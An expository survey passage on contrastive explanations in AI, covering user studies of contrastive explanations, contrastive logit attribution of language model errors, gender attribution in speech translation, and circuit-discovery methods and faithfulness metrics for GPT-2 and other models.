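The group with predicted foils learned significantly more than the group with one-sided explanations, by eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence that contradicts one's own beliefs, gained more from the predicted foils than people who scored low (52 percent correct afterwards, compared with 42 percent). Nobody tested whether the learning lasted.

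Contrastive explanations did not help people resist bad advice. The study's design may be partly responsible. Whenever the system recommended the wrong exercise, the foil was a worse one, so the contrast gave people a reason to prefer the system's mistake.

A person's own choice should be the ideal foil, but participants whose explanations used it did not learn significantly more than those given one-sided explanations. Some of their explanations were not contrastive, because anyone who agreed with the system saw a one-sided explanation. They also felt less competent and less free than participants who saw the predicted contrast before deciding. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, because the system seemed to criticise every decision that differed from its own.

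### Ranking six kinds of explanation

Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds of "rather than" contrast: between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between one thing at two times. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) tested explanations based on these contrasts, along with others. The table applies its six types of explanation to the refused loan.

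| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete | "Your income added 30 points, your time in the job added 10 and your missed payments took away 20. You needed 40." |
| Counterfactual | "With an income of 50,000, you would have got the loan." |
| Contrast with another person | "We approved someone who had no missed payments." |
| Contrast with the past | "We approved your last application, when you had no missed payments." |
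| Similar case, few features | "We also refused someone else with two missed payments." |
| Similar case, all features | "We also refused someone with the same income, time in the job and missed payments." |

In the survey, 698 people each read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a predicted late arrival in a driving app, a good or bad medical diagnosis, or a good or bad film recommendation. They then ranked all six explanations. Overall, they ranked the complete one first for sufficiency, understandability, trust, usefulness and general preference. They found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but said it helped them most to understand the decision.

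The loan scenario was the exception. People in it liked the complete explanation less than people in the other scenarios did, and they liked the counterfactual and the contrast with another person most. In the late arrival scenario, the contrast with the past ("there was heavy snow last night", unlike on a normal day) did about as well as the complete explanation, as did the contrast with another person in the bad diagnosis scenario.

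Written comments help explain the rankings. Some people found counterfactuals and contrasts with others useful because they could act on them. But 14 people disliked being compared with others and 13 disliked comparisons of any kind, while 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves. About a fifth of participants cited particular features in their reasons. In the loan scenario, some were sure that income or employment must have been decisive, and preferred explanations that mentioned it. An explanation could satisfy such preferences by being plausible, without being faithful to the model.

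### Why the results differ

Length accounts for part of the disagreement. The maze study varied length and contrast separately, but the exercise study did not. Its contrastive explanations left out every consideration on which the two exercises were equal, and this brevity might have helped people learn. The group with random foils provides a partial check, since its explanations had the same selective format. That group scored 41 percent, close to the 39 percent for one-sided explanations, so brevity alone probably doesn't account for the 47 percent with predicted foils. But the difference between random and predicted foils was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice, which would make the two groups more alike.

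The foils also had different origins. Miller's argument is about a person who expected Q and got P. The exercise study came close to this, since its foil was the mistake a person was predicted to make. In the maze, the foil was a policy the researchers had taught participants a few minutes earlier. Participants had no reason to expect Bob to behave like Alice, so "same as Alice" shortened the tree but didn't correct a misunderstanding.

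Participants in the maze study also had to remember Alice's policy, whereas the exercise study showed the foil on the screen. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this extra load as a possible reason why contrastive explanations did worse. This is plausible, but they have little direct evidence for it. All but one of the 51 participants could recall the policy halfway through, and an additional test found no significant effect of referring to Alice. In the exercise study, ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between groups. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system, participants liked comparing the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. Even a contrastive explanation that leaves out many causes may add to a busy supervisor's workload, because it gives them a second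 option to think about.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Predicting Bob's action anywhere in the maze requires knowledge of the whole policy, which suits a complete explanation, much as fuller explanations suited people learning how the music recommender worked. The exercise study measured skill at choosing exercises, not understanding of the system that recommended them. Even for the same explanations, results can depend on what is measured. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

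Ahn and Alikhani measured only what people thought of the explanations, which may be a poor guide to what people would learn from them. In the exercise study, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, and those who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less.

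## Contrastive attribution of language model errors

Those user studies presented contrasts as sentences and decision trees. Researchers can also build a contrast into the calculation of feature attributions. This is especially useful for language models, which choose each token from tens of thousands. When a model writes a wrong token, an engineer wants to know why it chose that token instead of a correct one.

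### Subtracting one score from another

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is eᵈ times as probable as the second. Contrastive attribution explains this difference in logits instead of the chosen token's logit alone.

The idea came from work on classifiers. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, start from a network's last step, which multiplies a list of internal values, h, by a list of weights, w, for each possible output. The difference between two scores is therefore:

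score(fact) − score(foil) = h · (w_fact − w_foil)

Anything in h that supports both outputs equally cancels out. The reasons for labelling a biography "dentist" rather than "accountant" can therefore differ from the reasons for "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended contrastive explanation to language models. In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution gives most of the credit to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking".

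The table shows how subtraction helps, using invented contributions to three logits. "Can" and "you" contribute nothing.

| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.5 | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| from | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

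"From" dominates the ordinary attribution for "barking" but cancels out in both contrasts, because it adds 4 to every logit. "Dog" explains why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it didn't write "walking". Yin and Neubig's method picked out the same two words. With these numbers, the logit for "barking" is 1.6 higher than the logit for "crying", so "barking" is about five times as probable (e^1.6 ≈ 5).

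### How much the contrast helps

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences in which one word determines which sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive attributions generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary attributions did, and ordinary attributions did not always do better than random numbers.

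The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two tokens GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 percent with one kind of ordinary attribution and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version. In the half of the cases where GPT-2 was wrong, the contrastive version raised their accuracy only from 48 to 52 percent, which is about chance.

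A contrast also adds little when there are few possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) found almost perfect agreement between contrastive and ordinary attributions for models that rated texts as positive or negative. Even when models chose among five medical occupations, the two kinds of attribution matched people's rationales about equally well. Choosing the next token of a text is different because it settles grammar, topic and tone at once, and a foil can separate these.

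### Finding errors that one token could repair

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to errors that two small models made on four standard benchmarks. The models are from the open Qwen3 series and have 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers fitted in training).

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Average input, in tokens | Usable failures |
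|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step work with simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

For each failure, the researchers looked for a target token, the earliest token at which the output left a correct path. Four large language models each proposed one, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose tokens within three tokens of each other in 87 to 89 percent of cases, but at least two chose the same token in only 56 to 74 percent. Exact agreement matters because the attribution explains one specific token.

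The researchers then needed a contrast token that would correct the course of the output if it replaced the target. They chose the highest-ranked token that worked from the model's own top ten. If none did, they tried the top ten of a stronger model, and as a last resort chose a token by hand. Tan and colleagues describe the rule as strict, but in an appendix they require only a token that would "plausibly lead to a more correct continuation".

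Finally, the target's logit had to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1. At that threshold, the model gives the wrong token about 2.7 (e¹) times the probability of the better one. Smaller gaps could be noise, since a change in numerical precision can shift logits by up to about 0.5.

About four in five failures dropped out. The lack of a contrast token eliminated 67 percent of the failures on IFEval, 68 percent on GAIA2, 38 percent on MATH and 37 percent on EvalPlus. On EvalPlus, another 43 percent dropped out because the researchers could not identify a target token. (These figures don't fully match the usable shares. On IFEval, the published losses would leave 13.5 percent.)

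This selection favours errors that depend on a single word. It leaves out errors that build up over many steps and errors the model is unable to avoid, which may be the ones a developer most needs to understand. A looser rule might include some of them. Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the error stayed the same.

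### Tracing the difference back to the input

In a real network, each word's contribution passes through many layers of computation, so nobody can read it off as in the "barking" table. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit difference at the output and divides it among the values in the layer below, then repeats this down to the input words. Tan and colleagues used a variant called AttnLRP, whose rules Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*:

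- In a weighted sum, each term receives relevance in proportion to its share of the sum. If a value of 4 is made up of 6 and −2, and has a relevance of 2, the two terms receive 3 and −1.
- When a function transforms a single value, the relevance passes through unchanged.
- When the network multiplies two values, each receives half the relevance.
- When the network rescales values to a standard spread, the method treats the spread as a constant, which turns the step into a weighted sum.
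- When the network converts scores into attention weights, each score receives its own value times its gradient. This step does not preserve the total.

A word's relevance is the sum of the relevance scores of the values that represent it. Positive relevance supports the wrong token, and negative relevance supports the contrast token.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule for products is flawed because the relevances depend on how the multiplications are grouped. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Yet in both cases, setting any one number to zero removes the whole 24. On short film reviews, AttnLRP's scores correlated at only 0.22 with the effect of removing each word, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP, an older variant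 that passes no relevance through the attention weights. On longer reviews, the two methods' correlations were almost equal.

The choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP seems to matter little for diagnosing errors. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues hid the input tokens that each method scored highest until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient method. The test shows that the hidden tokens supported the error, but not that hiding them would make the model write the right token. Results may differ for other models. When Arras and colleagues explained choices between singular and plural verbs, AttnLRP was best at finding the subject in Llama 3 models, but a different method was best in GPT-2.

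### What the heatmaps revealed

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, a heatmap of the input alone showed a likely cause of the error in most of the usable cases. One IFEval task was to write a Japanese itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted strongly against the comma, but its relevance was clearly negative only in Qwen3-4B and not in Qwen3-0.6B.

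One EvalPlus problem asked for the even digits between a and b, regardless of which was larger. The correct code starts from the smaller number, but Qwen3-0.6B started from a. The "(a" in the prompt's function definition had high relevance in the heatmap, which suggests that the model had copied it. The same text had much less influence in Qwen3-8B.

Tan and colleagues sorted the explained failures into those where relevant words had too little influence, those where irrelevant words had too much, and those with both faults. Too little influence was the most common fault on all four benchmarks. Ordinary attribution has trouble finding this fault because a word that should have mattered but didn't looks the same as any other unimportant word. The contrast helps by showing which words should have had negative relevance.

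These classifications rest on human judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on whether the heatmap or graph explained a failure in 71 percent of IFEval cases, 50 percent of MATH cases and 47 percent of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed in 88 percent of EvalPlus cases. No second figure was published for the other benchmarks. The annotators also knew the right answer in advance, which can influence what they look for in an explanation. For example, someone who knows that the comma was the mistake will look for the word "commas".

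### What the cross-layer graphs add

A heatmap gives each word one total for its relevance. An attribution graph shows how that total built up, with a node for each word position at each layer and a connection wherever relevance flows from one node to another. Tan and colleagues kept only the strongest connections, enough to carry 85 percent of the relevance between layers, which makes the graphs easier to read but less comprehensive.

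One graph explained a failure that the heatmap had left unclear. A prompt asked for two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request first. Qwen3-0.6B repeated it correctly but then copied the prompt's next word, "First", instead of opening the brackets. The heatmap showed strong influences on both sides and no clear reason why "First" scored 5.25 logits higher, which is odds of about 190 to 1.

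According to the graph, the two sides grew at similar rates through the lower layers. At layer 16, the relevance of the brackets jumped from 6.7 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". But "First" ended with the larger total. It made large contributions to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets did so only at layers 22 and 24.

This explanation is deeper than the heatmap if depth means describing the inner mechanism, but not in Buijsman's sense, because it covers one prompt and gives no rule for when copying will override an instruction. The graph alone also cannot show that changing layer 18 would change the output. Showing that requires an intervention inside the network, as in research on circuits.

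The graphs were least useful for mathematics, where many failures remained unexplained. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power 20 and had written "1.4", then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Each node in the graph sums all the values at one position, which may hide the faulty calculation. In another case, almost all the relevance came from the marker at the start of the text and from biases inside the model, and very little came from the reasoning it had written.

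Tan and colleagues also looked for types of failure among 23 graphs of cases that the heatmaps had not explained. They grouped the graphs by how relevance grew across the layers and then by where it came from, but the two groupings differed, so they found no clear types. Across the graphs, though, the largest shifts usually came between layers 20 and 26 of the model's 28. The researchers suggest correcting errors there, but haven't shown that this works.

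### Larger models and later training

Tan and colleagues ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval cases that the smallest model had failed, and the larger models favoured the contrast token in most of them. In those cases, the instructions in the prompt clearly counted against the error, which they had not done in the smallest model. In the cases that stayed wrong, the pattern of relevance hardly changed with model size.

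They also followed Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers published versions from different stages of training. They collected errors from an early version, trained for 1,000 steps on example answers, and examined the same cases in later versions. The preference for the wrong token fell steadily. The largest change in relevance came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly because the task description and the answer so far gave less support to the error.

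Tan and colleagues go somewhat too far in taking both results as evidence of genuine improvement rather than superficial change. Relevance divides up the logit difference, so the two tend to fall together whatever the reason for the improvement. The finding about which part of the prompt changed in relevance is more informative. Some of the improvement could also be due to chance, because the researchers had picked cases that the early version got wrong. Comparing versions brings the explanation closer to depth as Sheh and Monteath define it, the route from training to behaviour, but it shows only when the change happened and doesn't identify the training examples behind it.

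### Grammatical gender in speech translation

Speech translation provides ready-made foils. In Italian, the "curious" in "I was curious" is "curiosa" if the speaker is a woman and "curioso" if the speaker is a man, and the English words alone don't indicate which to use. To explain a model's choice, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, hid random patches of the spectrogram (an image of the sound's frequencies over time) and recorded how the probabilities of the two forms changed.

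The usual contrastive score subtracts the fall in the foil's probability from the fall in the target's. It works badly when the target is far more probable than the foil.

| Hidden patch | Probability of "curiosa" | Probability of "curioso" | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Part of the word "curious" | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A cue in the speaker's voice | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

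Hiding part of "curious" makes both forms ten times less probable and has no bearing on gender, yet its difference score is nearly as high as the voice cue's. Jacovi and colleagues' relative score measures how much the target's share of the two forms' combined probability falls, so it correctly gives this patch zero. For single tokens, this share depends only on the logit difference, so explaining logits, as Tan and colleagues do, avoids the same problem.

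For translations into French, maps based on the difference score correlated at 0.93 with non-contrastive maps, while maps based on the relative score correlated at 0.33. After Conti and colleagues deleted the top 2 percent of features chosen by the difference score, the model produced either the feminine or the masculine form less than 20 percent of the time. With the relative score, it still produced one of the two more than 30 percent of the time after they deleted 20 percent of features. Among the cases where the model still produced a gendered form, deleting the top 5 percent of features chosen by the relative score changed over 70 percent of feminine forms to masculine.

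*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, looked at which sounds mattered. The most influential word was often "I", which has no gender in writing but carries the speaker's voice. The resonances that distinguish vowels mattered more than pitch, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed. These findings come from the 37 to 47 percent of examples in which deleting up to 20 percent of the features changed the gender. The models were also older ones, chosen partly because their training data is public.

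Masculine forms were much harder to change. In the first study, deletion turned only about 30 percent of them feminine, perhaps because masculine is the model's default. The follow-up supports this explanation. With all information from the recording removed, the same model still gave masculine forms an average of 74 to 81 percent of the two forms' combined probability, although they made up only 68 to 71 percent of the corresponding pairs in its training data. A map of the recording can't show a default like this, because the default is in the model.

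## Circuits in language models: faithfulness, completeness and size

A circuit is a part of a neural network said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers test what each component of a circuit does by altering the network while it runs, which Tan and colleagues did not do for their graphs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the best-studied circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

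The right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". On 100,000 sentences of this form, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Activation patching

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. An attention head moves information from one word's position to another's, while an MLP processes each position separately. Activation patching measures what a single head contributes, in three runs of the model:

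1. Run the model on the original sentence and note how strongly it prefers "Mary".
2. Run it on an altered sentence and record the head's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but replace the head's output with the recorded one.

If the preference for "Mary" shrinks in the third run, the head was carrying information that differs between the two sentences.

The altered sentence therefore works much like a foil. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is the same as in the original, and a name should still come next, so patching preserves that information. It removes the information that one name appears twice. The resulting circuit explains why the model writes "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it writes a name rather than "the". This fits Lipton's condition on contrastive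 explanations.

Wang and colleagues switched off many heads at once by replacing each head's output with its average over many altered sentences. They avoided the simpler option of setting the output to zero, because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual level of activity.

### How GPT-2 small finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected it directly and then for heads that affected those. They found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups by function.

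| Group | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | Use that record, at the second "John", to signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Duplicate token heads | Find the first "John" directly and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
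| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Together the heads carry out a simple procedure: find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

The evidence for each group combines patching with tests of what the heads do on other inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave the name movers other names, each head had the name it was given among the five words it promoted most in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative name movers are harder to explain, but the researchers speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

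When the researchers switched off all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over. They had expected this to destroy the behaviour. They suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model detects the giver by looking for a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John's gift raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23 percent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

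### Three tests of a circuit

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally. M is the whole model, C is the circuit, K is any group of heads in the circuit, and v is a single head. The three tests use these quantities:

- faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small;
- completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K;
- minimality: |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for some K that does not contain v.

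On the first test, the circuit alone gave a logit difference of 3.10, which is 0.46 below the whole model's 3.56. The circuit therefore recovered 87 percent of the effect.

The completeness test checks whether the circuit and the model respond in the same way when the same heads are removed from both. They did when Wang and colleagues removed random groups of heads or all the heads with one function. But a search for the groups that made the two differ most found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original effect. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, and the researchers could not say what most of those groups had in common.

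Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. The least important head changed the logit difference by about 1 percent of its original value.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, differed from the whole model by only 0.1, so it looked more faithful than the full circuit. But removing random groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

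None of the tests covers the MLPs, which stayed on throughout. GPT-2 small can't do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer is switched off. The circuit's 87 percent therefore comes from 26 heads together with every MLP in the model.

### How the method changes the score

Researchers who test a circuit have to decide what to switch off, what to put in its place and how to average the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then varied the choices for Wang and colleagues' circuit:

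- Replacing individual connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the score. In the version closest to the circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it, the median was well over 100 percent.
- Using values from one altered sentence instead of an average lowered it.
- Replacing values at every word position, instead of sparing the positions that belong to the circuit, lowered it.
- Averaging over more altered sentences raised it.
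- Sentences that name the giver first scored higher than sentences that name the recipient first.

The faithfulness score even depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences for two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a perfect score of 100 percent, although the circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. In the real data, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

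Some of these choices change what is being measured as well as the score. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network, built to follow a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection's value to zero breaks the program, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Replacing the value with one from another input has no effect, because the positions are the same in every input. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but only because their results were compared with a circuit defined by the first test. All three made no mistakes when the circuit was defined by the second.

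A researcher can therefore use zeros to study how GPT-2 decides that a name should come next, and averages to study how it chooses between names. This defence doesn't apply to the order of averaging or the number of altered sentences, which have nothing to do with what the circuit is supposed to explain.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Backup heads are an example of redundancy, the main reason an incomplete circuit can look faithful. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem by treating a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

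In their toy circuit, A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and an ADDER gate sums the two results. If the AND and OR gates each contribute 1 when on, the full output is 2.

The two ways to test a part are noising and denoising. Noising switches the part off in a normal run. Denoising switches it on in a run on the altered input, where everything else is off.

| Part | Output after noising (normally 2) | Output after denoising (normally 0) |
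|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A4 | 2 | 1 |

Noising one part at a time reveals A1 and A2 but misses A3 and A4, because either of the latter two is enough without the other. Denoising one part at a time gives the opposite result, because restoring A1 or A2 has no effect unless the other is also restored.

Many search methods make each change permanent if it has no effect. With noising, such a search switches off A3, which doesn't change the output. Switching off A4 then lowers the output, so the search keeps A4. With denoising, the same kind of search misses A1 but finds A2. The table compares the two resulting circuits with the complete one.

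| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A4 (noising) | 2 | 1 |
| A2, A3, A4 (denoising) | 1 | 0 |
| All four parts | 2 | 0 |

The noising circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, since A3 keeps the OR gate on after the circuit is removed. The denoising circuit is complete but unfaithful. The columns correspond to ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, applied to parts of a network instead of words.

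Most search methods use noising alone. Chen and colleagues combined it with denoising and tested the combined method on three tasks in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits of the same size, and removing them hurt the model's performance more. In the circuit for names, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

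The gates are an idealisation. None of them represents one part blocking another, which is how the S-inhibition heads work. The method also assigns connections to gates based on which of two searches found them, so it can mislabel some connections if one search finds many more than the other.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

In the toy circuit, a noising search that tested A4 before A3 would have kept A3 instead, so two runs can produce different circuits from the same model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections whose loss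 barely affects the output.

Some circuits came from sequences of common words and others from sequences of rarer ones. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared 37 percent of their combined connections, only slightly less than the 39 percent shared by circuits from separate samples of the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the circuits were specialised by word frequency.

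To test for specialisation, the researchers added the connections unique to one band to a core that all the circuits shared. The added connections helped on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' accuracy. The method did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate mechanisms, but it could still have missed differences at particular word positions or inside a single head.

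Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero. A circuit can therefore be both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour without being the only such circuit. So the phrase "the circuit for" a task is misleading, and a connection that appears in only one extraction is a poor basis for an explanation.

Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any head in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this shortcut inflated the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

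### Faithfulness at every size

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so a single score depends on where the researcher stops removing parts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of a model's connections to all of them. Their formula is:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

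Here m is a logit difference, and "nothing" means the model with every part replaced. A circuit scores 0 if it recovers none of the behaviour and 1 if it matches the model. It can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that lower the logit difference, such as the negative name movers.

The benchmark then plots faithfulness against size and calculates two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. The table gives invented results for two methods at four sizes.

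| Share of connections kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each area is a sum of strips, and each strip is its width times the average of its two heights:

- CPR of A = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.98
- CPR of B = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.85
- CMD of A = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.18
- CMD of B = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15

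Method A is better at finding the parts that help the model answer correctly, while Method B is better at finding circuits that behave like the model, including the parts that hurt its performance. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims legitimate and attribute earlier confusion to using one word for both.

EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, performed best on average in the benchmark. Its CMD for the names task in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen connections. Actually patching every connection did slightly better there, at 0.02, but its CMD was 0.49 on the same task in another model, Qwen-2.5. One possible reason is that the researchers used fewer examples for this method because it is slow. Another is that testing connections one at a time can't predict the effect of removing several together, as with the OR gate.

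The two areas avoid an arbitrary choice of circuit size, but they give little weight to circuits small enough for people to read. Circuits that keep more than half of the model's connections take up half the width of the plot, while those that keep less than 1 percent take up a hundredth of it. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, so a circuit that keeps 1 percent of them still has about 320.

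### Learning to search for circuits

Methods such as ACDC and EAP-IG search for circuits from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train one program to remove connections from GPT-2 small. The program was trained on twelve behaviours and then searched for circuits for seven others. The table compares three behaviours, with faithfulness in brackets. Training included versions of the first behaviour but not the other two.

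| Behaviour | ACDC: connections | ACDC: model runs | EAP-IG: connections | Learned program: connections | Learned program: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 2,528 |
| Acronyms | 103 (0.94) | 3,401 | 100 (0.91) | 445 (0.96) | 2,427 |
| Capitals of countries | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

Faithfulness here compares the probabilities of all possible next words, so the 0.90 for names is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87 percent.

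For nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison, ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.9 with a smaller circuit than the learned program did. The learned program needed fewer runs per search, but training it took about 600,000 runs, and adapting it to each new behaviour took about 40,000 more. Khadka accepts that the program is not the best method by circuit size or compute, and presents it as evidence that skill at finding circuits can carry over to new behaviours.

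Earlier researchers had identified important components for six of the new behaviours, and the program's circuits included all of them or all but one. This is a weak check, because GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, and a circuit with several hundred connections can include most of them.

Country capitals were difficult for all three methods. Some behaviours may depend on so many connections that no small circuit is faithful to them.

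### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Heads and MLPs are large components that do many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a stand-in made of millions of smaller units, only a few of which are active at once. The paper calls these units features, although they are internal to the model and not parts of its input. Many correspond to recognisable ideas, such as being inside an acronym.

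When the stand-in replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones. To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between the stand-in and the real MLPs. The output then matches exactly, but nothing in the graph explains the error nodes.

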